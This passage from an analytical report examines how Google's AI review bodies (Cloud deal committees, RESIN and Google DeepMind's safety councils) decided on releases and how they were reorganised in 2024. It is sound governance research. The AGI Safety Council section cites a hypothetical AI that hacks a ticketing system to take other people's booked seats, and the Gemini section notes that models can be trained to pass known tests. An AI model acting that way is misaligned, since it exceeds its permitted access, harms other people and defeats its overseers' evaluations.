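Lemonaid had rejected three similar proposals in the previous year, including one from a credit card company. Pizzo Frey, who ran responsible AI at Cloud, and her counterpart in sales both wanted a general ruling. The committee decided to decline all deals related to creditworthiness until research on unfair bias had advanced enough. A clear rule would spare sales staff from negotiating deals that the committee would reject.

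Google's own account starts earlier, in 2019, when Cloud's product committee decided that a creditworthiness product built with current technology and data could treat people unequally by race and gender. The committee reconsidered in mid-2020 and reached the same conclusion. The deal committee then turned down "many" custom projects, though it may have approved others before the general policy. The accounts also differ on who voted. Reuters described a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, while Google's 2021 update described a deal committee of four senior executives. The committee may have shrunk in between, or the larger group may have advised the four.

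This is good evidence that a Cloud committee could refuse paid work, but weaker evidence that ethics alone decided the matter. A cautious lawyer might have given the same advice, because US law already forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, and a supplier whose system did so could expect lawsuits and angry customers.

Less is publicly known about several other Cloud cases. Kahn (2022) described two of them in *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires ‘Iced Tea’ and ‘Lemonaid’*, after interviewing Andrew Moore, the head of AI at Google Cloud. Iced Tea was the product committee's nickname.

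| Proposal | Objection | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New services that read emotions | Facial cues have different associations in different cultures | Executive council, 2020 | Held back |
| Thirteen more emotions, including embarrassment and contentment, for a Cloud photo tool | Followed the council's ruling | Iced Tea | Blocked |
| Software to judge call-centre callers' stress from their breathing and tone of voice | Possible racial or ethnic bias | Google Cloud; Lemonaid screened such requests | Declined |
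| Software to check that factory workers wear safety equipment | Managers could use it against unions, or governments against dissidents | Google Cloud; Iced Tea examined such products | Google was "wary"; no final decision is public |
| Cloud AI Hub, a site for sharing AI components | Google could not easily vet what outsiders uploaded | Google did not say | Launched, with rules and a promise to remove harmful content |

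The safety equipment case is the hardest of these because the proposed use could prevent injuries, and the objections concerned what a customer might later do with the same software. Few computer-vision products would pass review if reviewers treated every such possibility as decisive. Cloud AI Hub had a comparable problem, since strangers could upload almost anything, but Google judged the safeguards good enough to launch.

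Customers were already using the photo tool, while every other refusal described here involved something Google had not yet released. Google had released the tool in 2015 to sort pictures of people by joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. In 2021 Iced Tea was also reviewing these original categories and considering replacing the tool with one that described only movements, such as a smile or a frown. Iced Tea had not decided by the time Reuters published its report.

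### Imagen and Parti

Imagen and Parti, two Google models from 2022, generate pictures from written descriptions. AI Principles reviewers recognised that users could make deepfakes, pornography, scenes of violence and demeaning stereotypes if they could freely generate images of people. Google therefore blocked the models from generating such images during initial testing, even for its own employees. Google described the case at length in its 2022 progress update but did not say whether RESIN, research managers or the executive council imposed the rule.

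The rule was so broad that it banned harmless pictures of cyclists as well as fake photographs of politicians. Employees who tried the models were disappointed, especially because similar models from other companies could generate people, so the researchers looked for a safe way to relax the rule.

The researchers wanted to know whether a filter could block only photorealistic faces, meaning faces that might belong to a real person or resemble one. Google already had a program that detected faces in images, but it might not have worked on generated images, so the researchers tested it on 20,000 synthetic human faces they had produced. Google reported that the program worked well, and the researchers changed the rule to allow images of people as long as no photorealistic face appeared.

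Google did not publish the classifier's error rate. If the classifier had missed 1% of the faces, it would have let through 200 of the 20,000, and tens of thousands in a public service that generated millions. A modest error rate might have been acceptable for a test among employees. The researchers replaced a crude ban with a narrower one after an experiment. A good review process should encourage this, but users' frustration and the comparison with rivals prompted the experiment.

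The filter reduced the risk of deepfakes but did nothing about stereotypes, because a cartoon, like a photograph, can show every nurse as a woman. Google's early assessments found that Imagen tended to generate people with lighter skin, matched professions to Western gender stereotypes, and showed cultural biases in pictures of activities, events and objects. Human evaluators rated its images more favourably when they contained no people. Google traced much of the bias to training data collected from the web with little curation, and noted that researchers had few established ways to measure bias in image generators.

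For these reasons, Google decided not to release Imagen to the public without further safeguards. Meanwhile, RESIN was helping to work out how Google might let outsiders audit such models without opening them to everyone. Withholding a model protects the public from its faults, but also makes the public rely on the company's description of those faults.

In 2023 Google reversed its earlier position on generating images of photorealistic people. It wrote that its reviews had weighed the risks of deepfakes and misinformation against the benefit to small businesses and creators, who could make high-quality content to grow their businesses. Without identifying who "we" were, Google wrote that "we agreed on an approach" that sought to make image generation available with strict testing and guardrails such as safety classifiers and filters.

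Google gave no new evidence about the biases that had counted against Imagen when it explained the decision. In 2022 it had adopted a better tool for checking one of them, the Monk Skin Tone Scale, which has ten shades. This replaced a six-shade scale that a dermatologist designed in 1975 to classify sensitivity to sunlight, and which has too few shades for darker skin. Google may have used the new scale to check whether its image models still favoured light skin, but it reported no such result in its explanation.

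The safeguards had improved somewhat. Google now offered selected Cloud customers SynthID, a watermark that identifies an image as AI-generated. A watermark can help expose a fake, but only after someone has made it, and it has no effect on stereotypes. Classifiers and filters already existed in 2022, but the new policy made filtering harder. Detecting a realistic face is fairly simple, while deciding whether a realistic picture is deceptive requires some idea of whom it shows and how the user will present it.

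Competition was probably the main cause of the 2023 decision, although Google did not mention it as a reason. Small businesses would have benefited from realistic pictures in 2022 too, and deepfakes were no less dangerous a year later. The market, however, had clearly changed. Google called 2023 a turning point for AI as "a commercial technology", and most of its reviews that year dealt with putting generative models into products. Better safeguards made the decision easier to defend. Google's 2023 explanation concentrated on deepfakes, but in February 2024 it suspended pictures of people in Gemini's image generator because of how they depicted race.

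### How far to trust these cases

Almost all this information comes from Google's own reports or from interviews with the executives who ran the reviews. Reuters learned of the lending vote from Pizzo Frey, who sat on the committee, and Kahn heard about the call-centre project from Moore. Google had good reason to publicise decisions that made the process look careful, but not any case where a product team ignored its reviewers. It may also have kept some refusals quiet to protect customers. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that transparent and independent ethics committees might be better than any other solution, but did not think they were realistic.

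Cost is another reason for caution. Bill Foster, a US congressman who had held hearings on algorithmic discrimination, argued in the same report that companies asked to give up profits will point to their shareholders and competitors. Google did give up possible revenue from lending and from facial recognition, which Amazon was selling at the time. But these were new lines of business for Cloud. The teams behind Search, Ads, YouTube and Assistant all requested reviews in 2022, and Google has not disclosed refusing any of their products. Before ChatGPT, Google could also withhold a language model or an image generator without any visible threat to Search.

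The clearest refusals came from people with business authority. The executive council ruled on facial recognition and emotion, senior technical and business leaders ruled on voice models, and a Cloud committee ruled on lending. RESIN advised them and could restrict the release of research code, but no public case from these years shows it using its own authority to stop a product that a division wanted to launch.

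## Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council

DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had its own review group, separate from RESIN. Google now calls it the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC). The group dealt mainly with research for its first few years. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, and the council soon had to review the Gemini models, which Google planned to use in products across the company.

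### From an unnamed group to a council

In October 2017 DeepMind launched a research unit called Ethics & Society. Legassick and Harding (2017) wrote in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* that technologists must take responsibility for the ethical and social impact of their work. DeepMind seems to have begun formally reviewing its own projects the next year, when Lila Ibrahim joined as chief operating officer. Ibrahim (2022) recalled in *Building a culture of pioneering responsibly* that one of her first initiatives was "formalising" a leadership group that advised on the risks and social impact of DeepMind's research, so some version of the group probably existed before she arrived. She gave it no name or specific objective until it had met several times, because she wanted the members to talk candidly first.

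By September 2022 DeepMind had an Institutional Review Committee, which met every two weeks to evaluate projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating members included machine learning researchers, ethicists, engineers, and security and policy specialists. The members regularly suggested research and applications "to change or slow", according to *How our principles helped define AlphaFold’s release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022).

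Google has not explained how Ibrahim's group, this committee and the RSC are related, but they are most likely one body under successive names. In its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response*, an October 2023 letter to the British government, Google DeepMind wrote that the RSC had held regular review meetings for "more than five years", which puts the first in 2018 or earlier. The RSC's remit in late 2023 was also projects, papers and collaborations, in the same order.

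The committee worked under DeepMind's own Operating Principles, whereas the RSC applies Google's AI Principles. The change probably made little difference, because DeepMind's list of things it would not pursue had the same four entries as Google's, in nearly the same words.

### The AlphaFold release

DeepMind's fullest account of an early decision is about AlphaFold, a system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Biologists used to need months or years to determine a single shape. In 2020, while preparing to enter AlphaFold in an international assessment of such systems, DeepMind's staff realised that the system might solve the problem of predicting protein shapes, and began to consider what could go wrong if they released it.

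One fear was that somebody would use AlphaFold's predictions to cause harm with proteins. DeepMind consulted more than 30 specialists in biology, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights and other fields. They concluded that AlphaFold would not make such harm meaningfully easier, because so many practical barriers remained, and many argued strongly for free access. DeepMind had considered leaving out predictions in which the system had low confidence, but it included them, clearly labelled, because the biologists it consulted wanted them. According to TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety* (2023), low confidence is a good indication that a protein is inherently disordered.

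The committee then "endorsed" a set of releases: two papers in Nature, the source code, and a free public database built with the European Bioinformatics Institute. The database at first covered every protein in the human body and later grew to more than 200 million structures. TIME reported that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told reporters the benefits "far outweigh any risks". The same article described a warning from researchers at a drug discovery company, who had found that small tweaks to their own software could make it generate toxic molecules such as the nerve agent VX.

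This process was careful and improved the product. It provides little evidence about whether the committee could have stopped a release, because the outside experts and the project team both favoured this one. DeepMind also credited the experts with the important changes, so the committee's own contribution is unclear.

DeepMind's decision to withhold Gopher, a language model, was closer to a refusal. In a 2023 profile of Ibrahim for Time, Henshall reported that DeepMind had apparently developed Gopher by December 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, and did not release it because it tended to give factually incorrect answers. He did not say who made that decision. Like the early Imagen, Gopher was a research model, and no Google product depended on its release.

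### What the merger changed

Until 2023, Google's AI Principles reviewers assessed the large models that the company built outside DeepMind, such as LaMDA and Imagen. After the merger, the RSC began reviewing the successors of some of these models. *Imagen 3* (2024) reports that the RSC reviewed the third version of Imagen before launch.

Google's central reviewers continued to review products. For Gemini, Google DeepMind's staff assessed the model and the RSC reviewed their assessment, while Google's AI Principles team assessed applications built on the model, such as the paid chatbot Gemini Advanced. A model could therefore go through two reviews, first on its own and then as part of a product.

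Dividing the work this way makes sense because an application can add filters that the bare model lacks and can create risks of its own, for instance by attracting users under 18. But the product reviewers get the model after the laboratory has spent heavily on training it and other divisions have planned launches around it. If they find a fault in the model itself, they can add a filter or a warning, or ask for a delay that many people will resist. The most consequential decisions about a language model come before this review, and after the merger Google DeepMind made them.

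The letter to the British government also mentioned a Responsible AI Council, where senior Google executives considered "novel and high-risk issues" in developing and deploying models. Almost any new Gemini model could raise such issues, but Google DeepMind did not explain which council's decision would stand if the two disagreed.

### Members, staff and powers

Ibrahim and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility, co-chair the RSC, according to Google DeepMind's undated web page *Responsibility & Safety*. The other members are senior leaders of the laboratory who serve in rotation and are meant to represent its teams and functions. Google has not published their names. In 2022 DeepMind called the members of the earlier committee "experts" rather than leaders. More senior people may have taken over as the decisions became more important, or only the description may have changed.

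The Responsible Development and Innovation team prepares cases for the council. Its staff work with researchers to find out whether a proposed model or update might pose ethical or safety risks. If so, they together write a standardised Ethics and Safety Assessment, which sets out the model's risks and benefits, how each might arise and how the developers plan to address the risks. They revise the assessment as the model develops, sometimes with advice from outside experts. The council uses this assessment and the results of safety tests to reach its view.

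Google has described the council's role in model releases in several ways. In October 2023 Google DeepMind wrote that the council "makes recommendations" on whether to continue developing or deploying a model, and on what conditions. According to *Imagen 3*, the council reviews a model's performance "to make release decisions". In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), it "informs release decisions". The council decides on releases in the *Imagen 3* description and advises in the other two. Different teams wrote the documents, and they may not have chosen the verbs carefully. By February 2026 Google was saying that another body, the Launch Review forum, approved model releases.

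The council's strongest formal power comes from the Frontier Safety Framework, which covers severe risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. If tests suggest that a model is close to a dangerous level of capability, the laboratory draws up a response plan, which may pause deployment or further development. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of AI companies' policies, quotes the clause on who approves these plans, which lists bodies "such as" the AGI Safety Council, the RSC "and/or" Google's Trust & Compliance Council.

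Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), such a model can go on general release only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" has judged the safety case adequate. (A safety case is a written argument that developers have reduced a model's severe risks to an acceptable level.) The clause quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* doesn't specify which of the three councils makes this judgment, and it doesn't apply to more ordinary faults such as bias or false answers. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also lets an "appropriate governance function" accept the remaining risk of a low-risk deployment, such as a release to a few trusted testers, without the usual assessment of dangerous capabilities.

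The council can also ask for research. Google DeepMind partly credited it for the SynthID watermark. The council's reviews of early models that handled both images and text also showed that the laboratory had no good way to measure discrimination across combinations of the two. According to *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024), this led researchers to develop and adopt new tests.

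Google has not said whether the council votes, identified any model that it refused or delayed, or disclosed whether the head of a product division, or Hassabis, can overrule an objection. OpenAI and Anthropic are more open about how such decisions are made, so outsiders know whom to hold responsible, although neither company's arrangement guarantees a cautious decision. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, noted in a comparison of AI companies that OpenAI's safety advisers make recommendations that its leadership can reject, under the oversight of a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for its safety policy decide, and the matter then goes to the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

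In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) still described the RSC as working across teams to monitor emerging risks and review ethics and safety assessments.

### The AGI Safety Council

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, leads a second group, the AGI Safety Council. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. The council analyses the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures, according to *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025).

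The RSC might consider whether an image model draws demeaning stereotypes, while Legg's council is concerned with extreme harm that could come from misuse, misalignment or structural causes. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to do damage. Misalignment is when the system pursues a goal its users did not intend. Dragan and colleagues give the example of an AI system that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks into the ticketing system to get seats that other people have already taken. Structural risks are harder to attribute to any one model or person.

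The two councils' responsibilities overlap. A model that could help an attacker break into a company's network raises a present concern for the RSC and possibly an extreme one for Legg's council, and the Frontier Safety Framework lists both among the bodies that may approve a response plan.

Legg's council also started with little support. Google DeepMind advertised, evidently in spring 2024, for a manager to run the council's operations and write analyses to inform its decisions. The manager would be its "first operational hire" and would help define how the council worked. Google had already released Gemini 1.0 by then. The post was in the Responsible Development and Innovation team, so the same staff served both councils.

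Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes another group, the AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board. The council advises the board and management on long-term opportunities and risks, and Google does not describe it as reviewing individual launches.

### The review of Gemini 1.0

Google introduced Gemini 1.0 in December 2023 in three sizes: Ultra, the most capable; Pro; and Nano, which runs on a user's device. The technical report, *Gemini* (2023), describes how Google DeepMind tried to make the models safe.

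Staff began with an impact assessment listing the benefits and harms they expected. They drew on academic research, similar exercises at other AI companies, expert advice, and unstructured attempts to make the models misbehave. The assessment mainly covered factual accuracy, child safety, harmful content, cybersecurity, biological risks, and how the models represented different groups of people. The laboratory then turned these concerns into model policies, which set standards on matters such as hate speech and harassment, and used the policies partly as an "indication of launch-readiness".

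Several groups tested the models against the policies. The developers ran tests throughout training to see whether the models were improving. A group outside the development team ran "assurance" evaluations at important milestones. It kept the questions from the developers and gave them only general findings, since developers who know the questions can train a model to pass the test without making it safer. Specialist teams inside Google attacked the models to find weaknesses, and outside organisations designed their own tests.

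The developers then tried to fix the problems found in testing. They listed about 20 types of harm, collected prompts likely to provoke each one, and trained the models on better responses. They also trained the models to be more accurate. On a set of factual questions, 3.4% of Gemini Pro's answers were inaccurate, compared with 7.9% for a version without this training. On questions that had no proper answer, such as those based on a false premise, Gemini Pro responded with suitable caution about 69% of the time, compared with 0% for the other version.

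The RSC reviewed the finished model and also gave feedback throughout the process on the impact assessments, policies, tests and fixes. It set specific targets for the tests in important areas such as child safety. After the reviews, staff wrote an internal model card for each "approved" model.

Setting targets was potentially the council's most useful contribution. If reviewers decide in advance how often a model may give a harmful answer, its developers will find it harder to argue as a launch date approaches that a poor result is good enough. RESIN's method for measuring risk had no such threshold. But Google did not disclose the RSC's targets, whether the models met them, what would have happened if they had not, or who gave approval.

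A later, longer version of the report contains more results. Early versions of the model were vulnerable to simple attacks and complied with requests that promoted violence or self-harm. The developers addressed these problems in subsequent models. In tests, Ultra and Pro had particular room for improvement on medical advice and harassment. In tests for dangerous capabilities, Ultra could solve entry-level hacking challenges but struggled with those that needed longer planning, and the testers judged it unlikely to provide chemical, biological or nuclear information that would lead to catastrophe.

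The council's work may have led to one finding about Gemini. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* connects the reviews of early models with bias tests, including one that uses photographs from households around the world. The Gemini researchers used the same photographs and found that their models worked less well on images from poorer regions and from outside North America and Europe. They wrote that this needed further work. Google released the models anyway, so the council's influence probably helped Google measure the problem better before launch, but not solve it.

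Google released Ultra later than Pro, and its attack specialists were still testing a December version of Ultra. The extra time presumably helped their testing. Google did not attribute the delay to the RSC, and no public evidence shows that the council delayed any of the three models.

### How the council differed from RESIN

The RSC was much closer than RESIN to the people who built the models. RESIN often had to wait for a team to apply, but staff at Google DeepMind could start preparing a case when researchers proposed a model. Some of the people who judged the cases were machine learning researchers.

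RESIN and the RSC also answered to different executives. From 2022 RESIN was in Google's compliance office, outside the divisions whose products it reviewed. The RSC's chairs were executives of Google DeepMind, the organisation under review, and King's responsibility team was part of Google DeepMind until Google transferred it in 2026. RESIN was therefore more independent than the RSC of the people whose work it reviewed, at least until a case reached the executive council.

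RESIN could in principle review anything at Google, but for years its reviews were largely optional. The RSC had a narrower field and seems to have covered it more thoroughly, at least for the leading models. Even for those models, the laboratory's staff wrote a full assessment only after deciding that a model "may pose risks". Neither body covered the whole path from a new model to a finished product. After the merger, covering that path required both, and each depended on the other to catch problems it could not identify itself.

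### Reviewing the laboratory from inside

The main argument for a council inside the laboratory is that it can act early in a model's development. *Building AI that benefits humanity* (Mai, 2024), an article on Google Cloud's own site, quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, comparing AI with aeroplanes and bridges, which engineers "design" to be safe "from the beginning". The point is sound for AI models, because developers can remove dangerous material from the data before training with modest effort. After training, they can train the model to avoid the subject or filter its answers, but determined users may get around both. An outside reviewer who first sees the model a few weeks before launch has missed the easiest opportunity to make it safer.

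Insiders also know more, because they can see unreleased models and failed experiments and can tell when a favourable test result means very little. A council of senior leaders can assign researchers to a problem it discovers, which RESIN would have struggled to do in another division.

The comparison with aeroplanes also supports the opposite case, because a regulator outside the company has to certify even aircraft designed to be safe from the start before they carry passengers. The RSC has no known outside members. Ibrahim, one of its chairs, leads the laboratory's work on responsibility but also runs its daily operations, so delaying an important model would require her to disrupt an organisation she is supposed to keep running smoothly. The rotating members have a similar difficulty, since a research leader who objects to a colleague's project may later need that colleague's support.

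One advantage of Ibrahim's seniority is that she has far more authority inside Google DeepMind than Jen Gennai had over Google's product divisions. If Ibrahim opposed a release, Hassabis could not easily ignore her. An independent reviewer without that authority might object more often but have less influence over releases.

The laboratory could make the council more independent and still keep the benefits of early access by adding outside members, letting the assurance testers report to Alphabet's board, or publishing the number of models the council has delayed. Publishing that number would be the easiest option and would not require Google to reveal any technical secrets.

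## The breakup of the Responsible Innovation team in 2024

Google moved the Responsible Innovation team (RESIN) into its compliance office in 2022. In January 2024 it split the team and sent most of the reviewers to trust and safety. Three months later it transferred the responsible AI researchers in Google Research to Google DeepMind. Google presented all these changes as improvements.

### The move to the compliance office

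The Office of Compliance and Integrity covers the whole company. Google said it moved RESIN there for "more centralized governance across all Google product areas", and called the move a milestone in the maturing of its governance. Google had also expanded the team that year.

There was a good argument for the move. Managers are used to doing what a compliance office tells them, whereas a team of ethicists usually has to persuade them. Governments in the United States and the European Union were also preparing rules on AI, and RESIN had just aligned its risk assessment method with those rules. If parts of the AI Principles were about to become law, it made sense to put the people who knew them best with those who would have to show that Google complied. Similarly, Google's privacy review had some of its force because a regulator was watching.

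Some members of RESIN were less happy because, according to Wired's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (2024), they feared their work would turn towards protecting the company. Protecting Google often protects its users too, but not always. A chatbot that makes lonely people dependent on it might harm many users without breaking any law, while one that reproduces song lyrics could get Google sued but harm few users. A compliance officer would naturally worry more about the lyrics. The former employee who spoke to Fox Business about the review process said reviewers' questions did shift in this way.

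RESIN doesn't seem to have gained much power at first, since employees still described most product reviews as voluntary in spring 2023. The compliance office may have helped make reviews of generative AI routine by the end of that year, but Google was also adding generative AI to so many products that it would have needed more reviews whichever office RESIN was in.

### January 2024

RESIN had about 30 people at the start of 2024, according to Wired. Jen Gennai, who had led the team since 2018, left her post as director in January. Sara Tangdall, an ethics reviewer and founding member of the team, left for the software company Salesforce. Google split up the remaining staff and moved 90% of them to trust and safety. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* called Gennai's departure sudden and reported that the changes had left employees doubting Google's commitment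 to developing AI responsibly.

Wired learned of no layoffs, but some reviewers had not been told how AI Principles reviews would continue. Google had counted more than 500 reviews in 2023, or about ten a week, so a month of confusion could have affected about 40 projects.

Google told Wired that the work would continue in a stronger form. Google had written in its 2023 progress update that it was working to spread many of its AI Principles operations "across different functions", so the breakup was probably not a sudden decision. No public evidence connects the breakup to a particular launch that RESIN had tried to stop.

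The compliance office and trust and safety were both in global affairs, Kent Walker's division. A conference profile of Gennai placed her team there too. The reviewers therefore still worked under Walker, but they no longer had a director whose whole job was the AI Principles. Gennai, as head of the ethics reviewers, could take an objection to senior executives. After the split, most of the reviewers belonged to a much larger department, whose head also handled issues such as child safety and election misinformation.

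Besides doing reviews, RESIN had tested AI products for bias through its product fairness team, ProFair. By the end of 2022, reviewers could also call on 423 trained volunteers in 98 offices, who looked for problems that people at headquarters might miss. The team also ran workshops and kept the library of past cases, which was especially important because reviewers can use a precedent only if they know it exists. Google did not mention ProFair, the volunteers or the case library in its main public update that spring, so it is unclear which of them survived the move intact.

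### Ethics reviewers in trust and safety

Trust and safety was a reasonable place for many of these people. Its staff assessed the risks of AI products, tried to predict how people might abuse them and set up safeguards. A reviewer there would be closer than RESIN had been to the people who write content rules and respond when a product goes wrong after release.

But people who fight abuse tend to take the product as given and ask how someone might misuse it. The AI Principles also require reviewers to ask whether Google should build it at all. The emotion-reading services that the executive council held back, for example, could have misjudged people even if every customer had used them as Google intended. Filters and bans on abusive users would not have solved problems like this, although the former RESIN reviewers could still raise them in their new department.

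The trust and safety department was also under strain after Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people in February 2024. Bloomberg's *Google Trims Jobs in Trust and Safety While Others Work 'Around the Clock'* (2024) reported that a manager had asked employees to volunteer for weekend standby to test Gemini's answers at short notice. One person told Bloomberg that the workload was overwhelming. At the same time, Google was laying off fewer than ten people from one trust and safety group of about 250.

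These cuts were small, at most 4% of the group, and did not affect staff working directly on Gemini. Google said it had planned them long before and the reorganisation would eventually let it add more trust and safety jobs. Bloomberg also reported that some staff responsible for making the company's AI safe and accurate had felt disempowered over the previous year, as Google sped up its releases to keep pace with OpenAI. This is more worrying than the layoffs, because extra staff would not help much if product managers had stopped listening to them. The weekend testing also came after Gemini's release, so it could only limit the damage.

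In February, the Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2024) published a shareholder proposal to amend the charter of the Audit and Compliance Committee of Alphabet's board. The amendment would have made the committee explicitly responsible for overseeing Alphabet's AI activities and ensuring that managers fully implemented the AI Principles. The proposal did not include a veto over launches, but it would have given directors a clear duty to find out whether the reviews were working. If managers had repeatedly overruled the reviewers, the committee would have had a reason to ask why.

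### The researchers move to Google DeepMind

In April 2024, Pichai announced in a note to employees, *Building for our AI future*, that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He also confirmed that Google had recently moved "other responsibility teams" into trust and safety, where it was spending more on testing. He did not name RESIN, but it was presumably one of these teams.

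Pichai's other two reasons were that the changes would make responsibility and accountability clearer "at every level" and would strengthen the exchange of information between the people who dealt with models, products and users. The announcement was part of a wider reorganisation meant to simplify decisions and help Google work faster. Google was also moving the remaining teams that built models in Google Research to Google DeepMind, and many of the responsibility researchers would have been separated from the teams building the models they studied if they had stayed in Google Research.

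Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* discussed the announcement in the context of the recent controversy over Gemini's answers on political and social subjects. Pichai did not mention the controversy, but he wrote that Google needed to be the best at releasing "accurate, trustworthy, and transparent" AI products. The controversy may have hastened the transfer, but Google had been bringing its model builders together since the 2023 merger, so it probably had enough reason to move the researchers anyway.

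The April transfer probably involved many more people than the January split. *Lift as you lead* (Jana, 2022) gave a combined figure of more than 200 people for RESIN and the responsible AI research centre led by Marian Croak. Unless RESIN shrank greatly over the next two years, most of them worked for Croak. Her centre was in Google Research, but Pichai did not list the teams that were moving.

These researchers studied how AI harms people and designed tests for those harms. Moving them put more of Google's expertise on AI harms inside the organisation that built Gemini. It did not take away anyone's veto, because the researchers did not generally approve products. Like the RSC, they gained earlier access to the models but lost some independence from the people who wanted to release them.

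At the end of the note, Pichai told employees that Google was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". Employees had been holding sit-ins at the company's offices. Pichai was discouraging protest, which had helped end the Maven contract, while Google was reorganising the formal reviews.

The table sets out the arrangement before and after the two transfers.

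| Work | Late 2023 | Reported to | After April 2024 | Reported to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing products | RESIN, and some divisions' own reviewers | Compliance office, in global affairs | Mainly trust and safety, as far as Google has disclosed, and some divisions' own reviewers | Global affairs |
| Reviewing Gemini models | RSC | Google DeepMind's leadership | RSC | Google DeepMind's leadership |
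| Research on harms and tests | Responsible AI teams in Google Research | James Manyika, who oversaw Google Research | The same teams, in Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis |
| Deciding the hardest product cases | Executive council | Google's senior management | Not stated in Google's May 2024 update | Not stated |

Pichai had a point about clarity, since Google now had one main home for responsibility work on models and another for work on products, instead of several overlapping ones. This division lasted into 2026, when the heads of trust and safety and of responsibility at Google DeepMind jointly signed Google's announcement, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026). But Pichai left accountability unclear. If Gemini gives a teenager dangerous advice, the fault might lie in the model's training or in the app's missing filter. He did not explain which executive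 would have to answer for it, or what would happen to a manager who released a product against advice.

### The lifecycle of May 2024

Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024) was the company's first substantial account of its new arrangements. Laurie Richardson, the head of trust and safety, signed it. Google described its responsibility work as a lifecycle of four phases:

1. **Research.** Staff study the harms that AI might cause and ways to detect them. Google had published more than 300 papers on responsible AI since 2012, and used one on the harms of algorithms in its risk assessments before launch.
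2. **Design.** Teams build in protections, such as rules on what a model may generate, filters on users' requests and the model's answers, and watermarks on AI-generated material.
3. **Govern.** Reviewers assess risks both in the model and in each product that uses it. Testers try to make the systems misbehave, and staff continue to watch for problems after release.
4. **Share.** Google publishes technical reports and model cards, and works with governments, researchers and other companies.

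RESIN's four steps had followed a single project from request to decision, while the lifecycle describes the company's activities in general. It has no step at which a named person or group decides whether to release a product. Google mentions launch decisions only in passing, when it says that adversarial tests inform them.

Google's list of common protections for language models has the same limitation. It includes a notice not to rely on a chatbot for medical, legal or financial advice, reminders to check its answers, a thumbs-down button and limits on risky subjects for younger users. These are sensible, but they are all designed for a product that Google is going to launch, so none of them would help a reviewer who thought Google should not launch it.

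Some parts of the lifecycle were better than what Google had described before, with more attention to products after release, when millions of people use them in ways no reviewer had thought of. Google reported that it had built a new team to look for unexpected harmful content in generative AI products. It also said it would apply lessons from incidents and live use to its longer-term work on protections. RESIN's procedures had included some later checks, but most of the published detail was about the period before launch.

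### Whether the reviews became stronger

Google's claim of a stronger process would be easy to test if the company published a few figures. The number of people assessing AI products would show whether they had time to assess them properly. The number of reviews would show how much of Google's work they covered, and the number of refusals and long delays would show whether reviewers' objections mattered. The last figure is the most important, although a low one could also mean that product teams had learned not to submit bad ideas.

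There is little public evidence on staffing. Most of RESIN's reviewers kept their jobs, but the team lost its founder and one of its most experienced members, and the department that took in the rest was already overworked. The May 2024 update mentions investment in AI testing but gives no staff numbers. Google may have hired many more people afterwards, but without figures one cannot tell how many of them judged whether a product was acceptable and how many tested it or built its filters.

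Google also stopped giving a figure for its reviews in its May 2024 update. The update doesn't mention the executive council, give an example of a launch that reviewers had blocked, or use the phrase "AI Principles review". Some of these omissions may be because the document covered only the first half of the year and was partly a guide for other companies. Google could have given a figure for the whole of 2024 later.

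A page of achievements in Google's February 2025 report lists more than 300 research papers, $120 million for AI education and 19,000 security professionals who had used a risk questionnaire. AI Principles reviews do not appear on that page or in the report's chapter on governance. Google had also changed the title of the series from "AI Principles Progress Update" to "Responsible AI Progress Report".

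The closest replacement is a count of red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to make a system produce something harmful. By February 2025, Google's Content Adversarial Red Team had conducted more than 150 of them. A year later, Google reported more than 350 in 2025 alone. If the exercises were of similar size, testing had grown considerably, and this is the best evidence for Google's claim. The later exercises also covered AI agents, which can do more damage than chatbots because they can take actions for a user.

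Unlike a review, a red-teaming exercise only identifies a product's faults. Someone still has to decide whether they are serious enough to delay the launch, and the company can still release the product however many faults the testers find. The old review counts had a similar weakness, since Google never disclosed how many reviews ended in refusal. Losing those counts therefore matters less than it might seem, but readers of the newer reports can no longer tell even roughly how many projects went before an ethics reviewer.

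Google's case studies also changed. In 2022 it explained at some length why it would not yet release Imagen. The main examples in the May 2024 update are research papers, watermarks and safety tools. They show what Google was doing to make AI safer but don't explain how it settled disputes between reviewers and product teams.

Outside auditors provide better evidence of improvement. In April 2024 the security firm Coalfire began assessing how Google Cloud managed AI risks, using a US government framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. Google later reported that its Cloud AI had received a "mature" rating and that the Gemini app, Google Cloud and Google Workspace had been certified under the ISO standard. No comparable outside assessment of RESIN is public. These audits are useful because a company has to show that it has procedures and follows them,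 but it could pass with procedures that let its executives approve nearly everything.

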